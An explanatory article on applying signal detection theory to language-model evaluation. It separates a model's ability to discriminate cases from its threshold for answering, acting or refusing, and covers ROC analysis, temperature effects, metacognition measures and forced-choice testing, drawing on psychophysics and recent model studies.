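# Separating competence from commitment thresholds when evaluating language model capabilities

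## How signal detection theory separates ability from willingness to answer

Signal detection theory is a method for analysing decisions based on uncertain evidence. It separately measures sensitivity, which is how well a decision maker distinguishes two kinds of case, and the criterion, which is how much evidence the decision maker requires before giving a particular response. Psychologists and engineers developed the theory in the 1950s to study how people detect faint lights and sounds. Researchers have since applied it to memory, medical diagnosis, baggage screening and, more recently, language models.

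Signal detection theory is useful for testing language models because a model can fail a question in two ways. It may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but decline, hedge, hold back from an action, or answer in a form the scorer cannot use. A plain accuracy score counts all of these as failures.

Two older OpenAI models illustrate the problem. SimpleQA is a benchmark of short factual questions that scores each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Why language models hallucinate* reports that o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. The o4-mini model attempted 99% of the questions and got 75% wrong, so it scored badly because it lacked the knowledge to answer them. By contrast, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and gave no specific answer to 52%, so its low score comes in large part from the questions it didn't answer. It probably couldn't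 have answered some of those correctly, but the percentages don't show how many. Its 22% is the minimum it would score if it had to answer every question.

The same ambiguity affects tests of whether a model acts when it should. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, on When2Call, a benchmark in which only some requests warrant calling a tool (an external function that the model can run). Their balanced accuracies, which average the score on requests that warrant a call and the score on requests that do not, were 0.65 and 0.64. gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The models told the two kinds of request apart about equally well but differed in how readily they acted, and teaching either one more about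 tools would not address that difference.

### The fixed threshold and what replaced it

Early psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli, assumed that perception has a fixed threshold, so a listener hears any tone above it and misses any tone below it. To find the threshold, an experimenter played tones of different loudness and asked which ones the listener had heard. But two people with equally good hearing can give different reports if one says "yes" at the faintest suspicion and the other only when certain. The test then makes the cautious listener's hearing seem worse.

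Gustav Fechner had supplied part of a better account by 1860. He proposed that when a person lifts the same weight repeatedly, its felt heaviness varies because of random noise in the nervous system. An 18-gram weight can therefore sometimes feel heavier than a 20-gram one, and a person who judges it heavier is reporting that sensation rather than guessing. The frequency of such errors indicates how far apart the two sensations are on average. *Rediscovering the Past* (Link, 1994) credits Fechner with the first theory to apply the mathematics of measurement error to human discrimination. His account did not include response bias, the observer's leaning toward one answer.

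Signal detection theory came to psychology from engineering. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall, of the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, wrote mathematical papers on ideal signal detectors, and their colleague Wilson "Spike" Tanner applied the ideas to psychophysics. In *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, Tanner and Swets (1954) analysed how people detect a light against a uniformly lit background. They treated detection as a decision based on noisy information, worked out what data different kinds of experiment should produce if this were so, and ran experiments to check that the theory was consistent across them. In *The human use of information*, published the same year, they reported that observers tend toward behaviour that maximises their expected gain. A fixed sensory threshold cannot explain this result, because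 what an observer stands to gain does not affect what the eye can register. David Green and John Swets later set out the whole theory in the textbook *Signal detection theory and psychophysics* (1966).

Researchers who used thresholds knew that people guess, and they had formulas to correct for it. The review *Signal-detection methods in personality and perception* concluded that these corrections do not help. It found that thresholds are defined arbitrarily, depend on the method of measurement, and confound what observers can sense with their criterion for reporting it. Correcting for guessing assumes that an observer either detects the stimulus or has no information about it. If evidence comes in degrees, that assumption is false and the correction subtracts the wrong amount for guessing.

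### Hits, false alarms and the two measures

Suppose an evaluator shows a language model 200 code files, 100 of which contain a security flaw, and asks whether each file is flawed. The flawed files are the signal trials, and the secure files are the noise trials. An answer of "flawed" is a hit if the file is flawed and a false alarm if it is secure. An answer of "not flawed" is a miss if the file is flawed and a correct rejection if it is secure. The hit rate H is the share of signal trials answered "flawed", and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of noise trials answered "flawed". The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − FA, so reporting them adds no information.

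In the standard version of the theory, each trial produces internal evidence that a single number can represent. This number follows one bell curve across signal trials and another across noise trials. The curves have the same spread and usually overlap, with the signal curve further to the right. The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between those centres.

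Nobody can see the curves directly, but the two rates are enough to recover both quantities:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. z(0.50) is 0 because half the area lies below the middle, while z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. When c is zero, the observer favours neither response. A positive c means that the observer gives the named response sparingly, and a negative c means that the observer gives it freely. The sign is hard to interpret unless the response is stated, because a model that gives "flawed" sparingly gives "sound" freely. Some texts place the zero elsewhere. In the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy measures c from the centre of the noise curve, and subtracting d'/2 from that value gives the c defined here.

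Now fix the model's sensitivity at d' = 2 and move only its criterion for answering "flawed". The formulas give these results for a test with equal numbers of flawed and sound files:

| Criterion c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 74% |
| 2 | 16% | 0.1% | 58% |

At c = 0 the model finds 84 of the 100 flawed files, and at c = 1 it finds 50. Its accuracy falls from 84% to 74%, although it extracts the same evidence from each file. An unbiased model with a sensitivity of only 1.28 would also score 74%, so we cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a model is capable but reluctant or simply weaker. Wixted (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory*, describes a case with the opposite bias, in which two people with equally good memories take a test of memory for faces. One is unbiased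 and scores 84%, while the other calls faces "old" too freely, with c = −1, and scores 74%.

The error grows when a test contains only signal trials. An evaluator who showed the model only flawed files would see its score drop from 84% to 50% and then to 16% as c rose from 0 to 2, and might report that most of the ability was missing. The evaluator could just as easily overestimate ability, since a model that answers "flawed" to everything would score 100%. Wixted calls testing only one kind of item "a surprisingly common mistake" in psychology. Both formulas require a false-alarm rate, which can only be measured with noise trials.

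Sensitivity (d') can be negative, which bias alone cannot produce. A tutorial from Claremont Graduate University describes a construction worker who claims that noise at work has left him totally deaf. The insurer plays him quiet tones on half the trials and silence on the other half. He says "yes" on 50% of the silent trials but only 10% of the trials with a tone, which gives a d' of −1.28. A deaf man would say "yes" equally often to both. The worker must be hearing the tones to say "yes" to them so much less often than to silence. If there are enough trials to rule out chance, below-chance performance like this is evidence that the respondent has the information and is answering contrary to it.

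### The curve behind a single score

One pair of hit (H) and false-alarm (FA) rates describes the observer at one setting of the criterion. If the criterion moves while sensitivity stays constant, H and FA rise or fall together and trace a curve called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC), with FA on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis. The table above lists four points on the curve for d' = 2. An observer with no sensitivity produces the diagonal, where H equals FA, and higher sensitivity bends the curve toward the top left corner.

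An experimenter can trace the curve by asking the same person to say "yes" freely in one session and cautiously in another. Confidence ratings require only one session. With a five-point scale from "sure it is absent" to "sure it is present", the experimenter first counts only the top rating as a "yes", then the top two, and so on. This gives four points on the curve from the same trials.

The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises sensitivity across all criterion settings. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen signal trial carries more evidence than a randomly chosen noise trial. Landy shows that it therefore equals the proportion correct of an ideal observer in a two-alternative forced choice, a test in which the observer sees one signal item and one noise item and picks the signal. At d' = 2 the AUC is 0.92. The reluctant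 model that finds half the flawed files would pick out the flawed file in 92% of pairs, if it responded to the same evidence in both tests.

AUC also has the advantage of not requiring the evidence distributions to have a particular shape. The formula for d' assumes bell curves of equal spread, and a single hit rate and false-alarm rate are not enough to test that assumption, because two measurements always fit two unknowns. The shape of the ROC is also evidence about the theory. If an observer had only two internal states, "detect" and "no detect", and otherwise guessed, as the threshold account holds, the ROC would consist of two straight lines, whereas graded evidence would produce a smooth curve. Psychologists still argue over which shape fits which task, and Wixted considers people's ability to give graded confidence ratings a problem for the threshold account.

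### What moves a rational criterion

A high criterion is not a defect in itself. Where an observer ought to set it depends on how common signals are and on what each outcome is worth. Landy derives the rule from expected value. The observer should respond "yes" when the evidence is at least β times as likely on a signal trial as on a noise trial, with

β = [P(noise) / P(signal)] × [(value of a correct rejection − value of a false alarm) / (value of a hit − value of a miss)]

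When the criterion c is measured from the midpoint, its best setting is ln(β) / d'. If signals and noise are equally common and the two kinds of error are equally bad, β is 1 and c is 0. The best c is higher when signals are rare or false alarms are more serious, and lower when misses are more serious. The frequency of signals and the seriousness of errors can favor different criteria. An airport baggage screener almost never encounters a bomb, which favors a high criterion, but missing one is a disaster, which favors a low one.

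The reluctant model's criterion, c = 1 with d' = 2, is the best possible one if about 12% of files are flawed and both kinds of error are equally bad. The model would then judge 92% of files correctly, compared with 84% for an unbiased model of equal sensitivity. The test in which half the files are flawed therefore penalises the reluctant model for a criterion that would suit ordinary work. The same criterion would also be best for a balanced collection if a false alarm were about seven times as bad as a miss.

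Because the formula divides by d', a weaker observer should shift the criterion further for the same stakes. At d' = 1, the best criterion under those conditions is 2 rather than 1. A rational observer who is less able will therefore also be more reluctant whenever the stakes favour caution. Sensitivity and criterion are still separate measurements, and a correlation between them across models does not show that the measurement has failed.

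When base rates or payoffs change, people usually move their criterion in the right direction but not as far as the rule requires. Scoring rules also act as payoffs. If a test awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know", any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. OpenAI points out that most scoreboards rank models by accuracy, which rewards guessing.

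### Language models as observers

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each token that could come next. Software then picks the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to its probability. When the question calls for "Yes" or "No", the evaluator can often read off the probability of each word. This gives a graded measure of how strongly the model favors one answer over the other, even if it answers "No" every time. Psychologists can't read such probabilities from a human observer, so they must ask for a confidence rating.

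*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) treats each factual question as a trial and the average log-probability of the model's answer as the evidence. Cacioli describes this mapping as "functional, not literal". It separates performance into components without assuming that a model perceives anything. The setup also differs from a laboratory listening experiment because the model generates the answer whose probability is measured, whereas a listener does not generate the tone.

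Developers train language models in two stages. They first train a base model only to predict text, using a very large collection of it. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which it learns to imitate example dialogues and then to produce answers that people or other models rate highly. Post-training can change how a model answers without giving it much new knowledge, so comparing the base and post-trained versions helps in studying reluctance to answer.

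*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested how well the theory used for human subjects applies to language models, using six base models and their post-trained versions. The models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and the prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. In many comparisons a model gave nearly the same answer to every text, which left little or no shift to measure. In the 14 comparisons without that problem, raising the stated share always shifted the criterion toward answering "AI" but reliably changed sensitivity in only three, roughly as the theory predicts. The change in base rate would shift an ideal observer's log-odds of answering "AI" by 2.77. The base models shifted by 6% to 51% of that amount, much like over-cautious human subjects, while five of the six post-trained models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount.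 A model's criterion therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and different wording can change it.

### Why a model fails to commit

A model's commitment threshold is how much evidence it needs before it gives a definite answer or acts, and evaluators usually measure it with c. Competence is what the model can tell apart or do when nothing in the test penalises or discourages a response. Evaluators can only estimate competence, because every test imposes some conditions. They also can't tell from a single value of c why the model held back, since there are at least four quite different possible reasons.

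An uncertain model may abstain, for example by replying "I don't know", or hedge by giving an answer weakened with qualifications or alternatives. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that o1-mini and o1-preview, early models that reasoned before replying, left questions unattempted more often than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o did. OpenAI suggested that the extra reasoning may let a model recognise when it does not know the answer. If so, abstentions carry information about competence, and scoring them as errors discards it.

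A refusal occurs when the model, or a filter around it, judges the request impermissible, even if the model is certain of the answer. The relevant evidence concerns the request rather than the answer, so refusals need their own criterion. The sign of this criterion, c, is easy to misread because, when refusing is treated as the "yes" response, a low c means more refusals.

A third reason is a preference for one of the answer words, independent of knowledge or permission. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models whether using a given tool in a described situation was wise, then reversed the question, for example by asking whether using it was a mistake. In the original wording "No" means leaving the tool alone, and in the reversed wording it means using it. A true reluctance to act appears in both versions, but a preference for the word "No" makes a model look reluctant in the original and eager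 in the reversal. The average of the two measured criteria therefore estimates the threshold for acting, and half the difference estimates the word preference. In four of the models, the word preference was large and the threshold for acting was close to neutral. The other twelve remained reluctant to act after the correction, so the word preference explains some of the apparent caution but not most of it. The order of the options can matter as much as the words. In Laubrock's tests, the base model OLMo 2 labeled 89% of a set of short chat messages AI-written with the options in one order, and none with the order reversed.

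Finally, the model may answer in a form that the scorer does not recognise. A base model may continue the prompt with something other than "Yes" or "No", in which case the probabilities of those two words describe only a small part of what it would do. Cacioli had people check 1,200 automatic scoring decisions and found that the scorer had marked 30.1% of the correct answers as wrong. The largest cause was an incomplete list of acceptable answers, and wordy replies accounted for about a third of these errors. Changing the model's willingness to answer would not recover those points, because the model had already answered correctly.

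The elicitation gap is the difference between how a model performed on a test and how it would perform with better prompting, tools or training. Reluctance to answer and trouble with formatting both contribute to the gap. So do problems the model could solve only with a calculator or more time, and moving the model's criterion for answering doesn't reduce that part of the gap.

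## Choosing what counts as the signal, the evidence and the response

Before calculating d' or c, an evaluator has to decide which trials contain the signal, what quantity serves as the evidence, and which response counts as "yes". These choices are obvious in a hearing test, but a language model evaluation usually allows several reasonable ones, and each produces a d' that measures a different ability.

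### Four kinds of trial

The evaluator with 100 flawed code files and 100 sound ones could ask the model whether each file is flawed, which calls for a first-order judgment, or a judgment about the world. The evaluator could then ask the model whether its verdict was right. That calls for a second-order judgment, which is about the model's own answer. Another option is to give the model a tool for patching code and record when the model uses it. The evaluator could also request attacks on the flawed files, some for authorised security tests and some for theft, and record which requests the model refuses.

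| Decision | Signal trials | Hit | False alarm | What d' measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this statement true? | True statements | Calling a true statement true | Calling a false statement true | Telling true statements from false ones |
| Is my own answer correct? | The model's correct answers | Accepting a correct answer | Accepting a wrong answer | Telling its right answers from its wrong ones |
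| Should I act? | Situations that warrant action | Acting when it should | Acting when it should not | Recognising when action is warranted |
| Should I refuse? | Impermissible requests | Refusing an impermissible request | Refusing a permissible request | Telling impermissible requests from permissible ones |

Dong and colleagues define hits and false alarms this way for acting, and *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) defines them this way for refusing. A model can have a high d' for refusal whether or not it could write a working attack.

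Reversing signal and noise changes the sign of c but leaves d' the same. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies signal detection theory to people who check AI-assisted work, with false statements as the signal. Correcting an error is a hit, and changing a true statement is a false alarm. Suppose a checker corrects 50% of the errors and changes 2% of the true statements. Then d' is about 2, and c, the criterion for correcting, is about +1. If the evaluator instead treats true statements as the signal and leaving a statement alone as the response, the same behaviour gives a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, so c is about −1. The reversal replaces H with 1 − FA and FA with 1 − H, and d' stays the same because z(1 − p) = −z(p).

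In second-order trials, the mix of signal and noise depends on how many answers the model gets right, which the evaluator can't set in the way they can set how many files contain flaws. If a model answers everything correctly, there are no noise trials, so the false-alarm rate can't be calculated. If the response is giving an answer rather than declining, c measures the commitment threshold for answering. But when a model replies "I don't know", the evaluator can't see whether the answer it would have given was correct.

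The evidence can be a confidence rating that the model states, the probability of the words in its answer, or a logit margin, which is the difference between the model's internal scores for two candidate answers. Laubrock used the margin between the answers "human" and "AI", averaged over both orders of the options, and converted the area under the curve (AUC) into sensitivity with d' = √2 × z(AUC). This method can detect sensitivity even when the model gives nearly every text the same answer. However, because the answers often depended on the order of the options, the resulting criterion, c, describes the averaged margin and not any single prompt.

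### Sensitivity depends on the task

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave three models the same three tasks, each with two possible answers. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each estimate of d' rests on at least 10,000 trials:

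| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.27 |
| Speech or writing | 2.31 | 2.52 | 2.30 |
| Deleted "the" | 2.84 | 1.26 | 1.24 |

The models are equally good at judging sentiment. DeepSeek is slightly better than the others at telling speech from writing, while GPT-5 has more than twice the others' sensitivity to a missing word. GPT-5 ran with its default reasoning setting and DeepSeek with reasoning off, which may account for some of that gap. Any statement about a model's competence therefore has to specify the task and the conditions.

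First-order and second-order sensitivity can also change in opposite directions on the same trials. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six models a list of word pairs, supplying the second word in some pairs and having the model generate it in others. Each model later said which words it had generated and rated its confidence. When models were told after each answer whether it was right, some became more accurate while their confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy, a decline that measuring accuracy alone would have missed. For Llama 3.3 70B, the area under the second-order curve fell below 0.5, so the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

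The criterion does not carry over from one test to another either. Across 18 models, Dong and colleagues found a correlation of −0.01 between the criterion for acting measured on their own test and the one measured on When2Call.

### Temperature changes more than the threshold

An evaluator who wants to trace an ROC needs some way of moving the criterion while sensitivity stays constant. Temperature looks like a candidate. It is a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. If the model gives token i a score ℓᵢ, software converts the scores into probabilities with

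pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

At a temperature T near zero, the model almost always produces its most probable token. As T rises, the probabilities become more even.

Cacioli's *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (March 2026) tested whether temperature affects a model the way payoffs affect a human observer. Cacioli preregistered the hypotheses and analysis. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its base version and Mistral-7B-Instruct) answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for 168,000 trials in total. These were second-order trials, with correct answers as the signal and log-probability as the evidence.

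Raising the temperature moved the criterion, but it also increased AUC by 0.071 to 0.146, while accuracy fell. A change in threshold alone would have left AUC unchanged. For the base version of Llama 3 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, c rose from −2.51 at the lowest temperature to −1.43 at the highest, and AUC rose from 0.751 to 0.857.

The model writes the answer being judged, so it may write a different one at a different temperature. At a low temperature, its errors are mostly answers to which it assigns high probability, which makes them hard to tell from its correct answers. A higher temperature probably adds errors to which the model assigns low probability, and these are easy to tell from correct answers. AUC can therefore rise even though the model gets more questions wrong. Cacioli accordingly treats the rise as a change in how the log-probabilities are spread, not a gain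 in knowledge.

Applying temperature after the model has answered avoids this problem but doesn't move the threshold either. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) asked models whether one thing directly causes another, saved the logits for "Yes" and "No", and rescaled them with different temperatures. Dividing two numbers by the same positive amount leaves the larger one larger, so every answer stayed the same. The models' apparent confidence changed, but AUC barely did. To shift the threshold, an evaluator would have to add a constant to one of the two logits.

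It is unclear how far the rise in AUC generalises. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) reanalysed the same 168,000 answers together with 56,000 from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. As temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, log-probabilities became much more informative about correctness for the base Llama model but stayed about equally informative for the other three models. The result for Mistral also depends heavily on how the AUC is calculated. At a temperature of 1.0, the March study gives an AUC of 0.713, while an earlier version of the reanalysis gives 0.855 from the same answers and scoring. The base Llama model is therefore the best evidence that temperature changes sensitivity, and this one clear case is enough to rule out treating temperature as a pure threshold control.

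The c in the March study is a position on a scale of log-probabilities, and as Dong and colleagues point out, each model has its own scale. It isn't a threshold for deciding whether to answer, because the models answered nearly every question. Cacioli tried to make the models more cautious with a conservative prompt. The two assistant models then refused 8.0% and 10.6% of the questions, but c moved by at most 0.11 and sensitivity fell by 0.11 to 0.25. The prompt seems to have disrupted the models' answers more than it changed their threshold.

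### When the two curves have different spreads

The formula for d' assumes that the signal and noise distributions have equal spread, which is often false. Some correct answers are facts that appeared thousands of times in a model's training data, while others are facts it barely retains, so the evidence for correct answers may vary more than the evidence for wrong ones.

An evaluator can check this by plotting z(H) against z(FA) at several criterion settings. If both curves are bell-shaped, the points fall on a straight line whose slope s is the standard deviation of the noise curve divided by that of the signal curve. A slope of 1 means the spreads are equal, and a slope below 1 means the signal trials vary more than the noise trials.

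An observer's hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (FA) might follow the line z(H) = 1.5 + 0.8 × z(FA). A slope of 0.8 is typical of human memory for studied items. With a lenient criterion, the observer has a false-alarm rate of 50% and a hit rate of 93%, which gives d' = 1.5. With a strict criterion, the false-alarm rate is 2.3% and the hit rate is 46%, which gives d' = 1.9. The observer's ability hasn't changed, but the ordinary formula gives a higher score when the observer is more cautious.

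The measure d_a corrects for this:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (the value of z(H) where z(FA) = 0)

For this observer, d_a is 1.66 at every criterion setting. It equals d' when s is 1, and estimating it requires at least two points on the curve.

Cacioli's March study found slopes of 0.52 to 0.84, with the two assistant models further from equal spreads than the base model. Cacioli's reanalysis reports slopes of 0.78 for Mistral, 0.91 for the Llama assistant, 1.01 for Gemma and 1.18 for the base Llama model, whose log-probabilities therefore vary more for wrong answers than for correct ones. Better scoring explains little of the change, because the base model's slope was already 1.18 under the old scoring. The cause may be that the March study grouped the log-probabilities into intervals of equal width, while the reanalysis used groups of equal size. Both analyses support using d_a, but they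 do not yet reliably show whether correct or wrong answers vary more for any of these models.

### Checking the measurement

If d_a reflects a real ability, a different test of the same ability should give a similar value. Cacioli therefore also gave the models a four-alternative forced-choice test. The comparison failed because the wrong options were too easy to rule out. The assistant models chose correctly 97.5% of the time, and this close to 100%, a few errors change d' a lot. The forced-choice values were higher than d_a, and Cacioli recommends options hard enough to lower scores to 70–85%. Even then the two values might differ, because picking the right answer from a list is a first-order judgment, while d_a here measures how well log-probability sorts the model's own answers.

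The measured sensitivity, d_a, depends heavily on which wrong answers serve as noise trials. In another check from the March study, Cacioli recorded the log-probability that each model assigned to the reference answers. The d_a was about zero when these correct answers were compared with the models' own wrong answers, but 1.7 to 3.4 when they were compared with random wrong answers. A model assigns high probability to its own wording, even when the answer is wrong, and may assign low probability to a correct answer in someone else's wording. Log-probability therefore measures fluency as well as correctness, and an evaluator can make a model look ignorant or expert by choosing which wrong answers to include.

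How answers were scored mattered just as much. In the current version of the reanalysis, from July 2026, Cacioli reports that the automatic scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it failed on correct answers inside longer sentences and some models write longer sentences than others. This contradicts Cacioli's argument in March that the missed answers lowered every model's sensitivity by a similar amount. Correcting the scorer raised Mistral's accuracy on TriviaQA from 42.7% to 56.0% and lowered its AUC from 0.855 to 0.792, so the error had made the model's log-probabilities look more informative than they were.

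An earlier version of the paper reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence. With the corrected scorer, this pattern weakened on TriviaQA and disappeared on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. The correction is incomplete, since 18.4% of the answers the scorer still rejects are correct.

### Comparing confidence with ability

Second-order sensitivity partly reflects first-order sensitivity. When a task is easy for a model, the model has strong evidence on most trials, so it has more information for distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Across the three models and three tasks that Servajean and Servajean tested, the area under the second-order curve correlated with d' at 0.9. Comparing two models by that area alone may therefore show only which one the task was easier for.

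Psychologists developed meta-d' to deal with this. The researcher first calculates d' and c from the answers to a two-choice task. Signal detection theory then predicts how often an ideal observer with those values would be right at each level of confidence, if confidence depended only on how far the evidence lay from the criterion. The researcher works backwards from the confidence ratings that the subject actually gave and finds the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce them. That value is meta-d'. Dividing it by the real d' gives the M-ratio:

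M-ratio = meta-d' / d'

An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the information behind the answers, and a lower value means that they use only part of it. DeepSeek had a meta-d' of 2.25 and a d' of 3.24 when judging sentiment, for an M-ratio of 0.69. Across all models and tasks, the ratio ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. The M-ratio can also reverse a comparison based on the second-order area. That area was higher for DeepSeek on sentiment (0.80) than for Mistral-Medium on speech versus writing (0.67) because the sentiment task was easier. Mistral-Medium still had the higher M-ratio, at 0.77, which means that its confidence ratings used a larger share of the information behind its answers.

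The M-ratio has limits even in the human experiments psychologists designed it for. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on data from people. The M-ratio depended only weakly on task performance, and Rahnev still recommends it as the default. But it becomes unstable when d' is below about 1, and when the same people took the test on different days, its reliability was only 0.42 with 400 trials each. Rahnev also warns against assuming that a ratio below 1 means lost information, since other factors can change it, such as mixing easy and hard items, which most language model benchmarks do.

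More basically, meta-d' needs a task with two possible answers. The original version of Cacioli's second study applied the M-ratio to all 224,000 open-ended answers, and Cacioli has since withdrawn those results. An open-ended question has no pair of alternatives from which to calculate a first-order d'. If the analyst uses "correct" and "incorrect" as the pair, d' and meta-d' both come from the same table of correctness and confidence, so their ratio stays near 1 whatever the model does. The remaining differences between models mostly reflected the slopes of their curves.

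Cacioli replaced the ratio with a measure that doesn't need two alternatives:

meta-I₂ᵣ = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before the model's confidence is known, and I(correct; confidence) is how much confidence reduces that uncertainty. A value of 0 means that confidence gives no information about correctness, and 1 means that it identifies every error. On TriviaQA, the values ranged from 0.15 for Gemma to 0.30 for the base Llama model. Unlike the M-ratio, this measure does not adjust for first-order ability, because open-ended questions have no d' to divide by.

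The difference affects how useful it is to let a model abstain. Cacioli kept only the half of each model's answers with the highest log-probabilities (50% coverage). Accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0% for the base Llama model and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma, so Gemma remained more accurate but gained less from abstaining. All four models are small by current standards, and four are too few to establish a general relation between accuracy and informative confidence.

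### Why calibration error is not a substitute

Developers often evaluate confidence with expected calibration error. To calculate it, they group a model's answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model with no calibration error is right on 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence.

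Cacioli gives an example of how this can mislead. One model reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time. Another is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence in its correct answers and 60% in its wrong ones. The first model has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence can't help identify its errors. The second has a calibration error of 16 percentage points (a gap of 5 points on the 80% of answers it gets right and 60 points on the 20% it gets wrong), yet any cut-off between 60% and 95% separates its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly.

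Calibration error can also change when neither sensitivity nor the criterion does. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* rescaled the saved logits of Gemma-31B with higher temperatures, which lowered its calibration error but left all its answers the same, including the wrong ones.

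## Forcing a choice between answers

In a forced-choice test, the subject must pick one of the offered alternatives. The simplest version offers two. For example, a listener hears two intervals, one containing a faint tone and the other silent, and answers "first" or "second". Every trial contains a tone and the listener only has to say which interval it was in, so a bias toward saying "no" cannot hide an ability to hear it. Someone who hears nothing will be right about half the time, whether they guess or always answer "first". A score reliably above 50% therefore shows that the listener can tell the tone from silence.

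An evaluator can do the same with code files by showing a model one flawed file and one sound file and asking which is flawed. The model could still reply that neither is flawed, or refuse to choose, so the evaluator can ignore the written reply and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two permitted answers. This is equivalent to checking the sign of the logit margin.

### From percent correct to d'

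Suppose that the flawed file produces evidence X, with a mean of d', and the sound file produces evidence Y, with a mean of 0. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The model picks the file with more evidence, so it is right whenever X − Y is above zero. If X and Y are independent, their variances add, and the difference has a mean of d' and a standard deviation of √2. The probability of a correct choice is therefore

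P = Φ(d' / √2)

where Φ reverses the function z and gives the share of the bell curve below a point. At d' = 2, P is Φ(1.41), or 92%. To go from a score to sensitivity, the evaluator calculates d' = √2 × z(P).

An unbiased model with the same sensitivity would score 84% when judging files one at a time, because accuracy on that test is Φ(d' / 2). It scores higher on pairs because each pair gives it two pieces of evidence for one answer. An evaluator who compares the raw percentages will see an eight-point improvement even though the model's ability has not changed.

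With m alternatives, one of them correct, the formula becomes

P = ∫ φ(x − d') Φ(x)^(m − 1) dx

Here φ(x − d') is the density of the evidence for the correct option at x, and Φ(x)^(m − 1) is the probability that every wrong option has less evidence than x. The integral adds up the product of these two terms over all values of x. It has no simple inverse, so evaluators find d' numerically or from a table.

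| Alternatives | Chance | Correct at d' = 1 | Correct at d' = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| 4 | 25% | 55% | 82% |
| 10 | 10% | 34% | 67% |

A score of 76% with two options and a score of 55% with four can therefore reflect the same sensitivity. The usual correction for guessing, (P − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m), still makes the model appear less competent as the number of options grows. At d' = 1, it gives 52% for two options, 40% for four and 27% for ten.

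The conversion assumes that the wrong options are equally plausible and that the evidence for each option is independent of the evidence for the others, but either assumption may not hold on a real benchmark.

### Correct choices by people who deny seeing

Forced choice can reveal information that people do not know they have. In *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885), the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow compared slightly different pressures on their own fingers. They made themselves answer even when they felt no preference, and they were still right more often than chance on those trials.

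The best-known cases involve brain damage. *Visual capacity in the hemianopic field following a restricted occipital ablation* (Weiskrantz, Warrington and colleagues, 1974) describes a patient, D.B., who lost sight in half of his visual field after surgeons removed part of his visual cortex. When the researchers made him guess, he could point toward objects in the blind half and tell an X from an O, although he generally denied seeing them and believed he was guessing. This ability became known as blindsight.

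Sceptics replied that D.B. might have a high criterion for saying "I see it". Anyone looking at a very dim light might deny seeing it and still choose its position correctly. On this account, blindsight is ordinary weak vision combined with cautious reporting.

*Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?* (Azzopardi and Cowey, 1997) tested this objection by measuring sensitivity in both designs with the same stimulus. If only the criterion differs, d' from the yes–no test should match d' from the forced choice after correcting for the factor of √2. The two matched in people with normal sight, but the patient's sensitivity was higher in the forced choice, so a cautious criterion cannot be the whole explanation. His criterion may have varied from trial to trial as well as being high, which would add noise to his yes–no answers and lower the measured d'.

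Whether blindsight patients see consciously is still disputed. Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight is qualitatively degraded conscious vision*, argues that they do, but poorly, and that they are reluctant to call it seeing. Peters and Lau (2015) applied forced choice to confidence in people with intact brains. Their subjects judged two briefly flashed and masked patterns, one of which was in fact blank, and then picked the judgment they trusted more. Peters and Lau found no sign that people could discriminate patterns while having no idea which judgment to trust.

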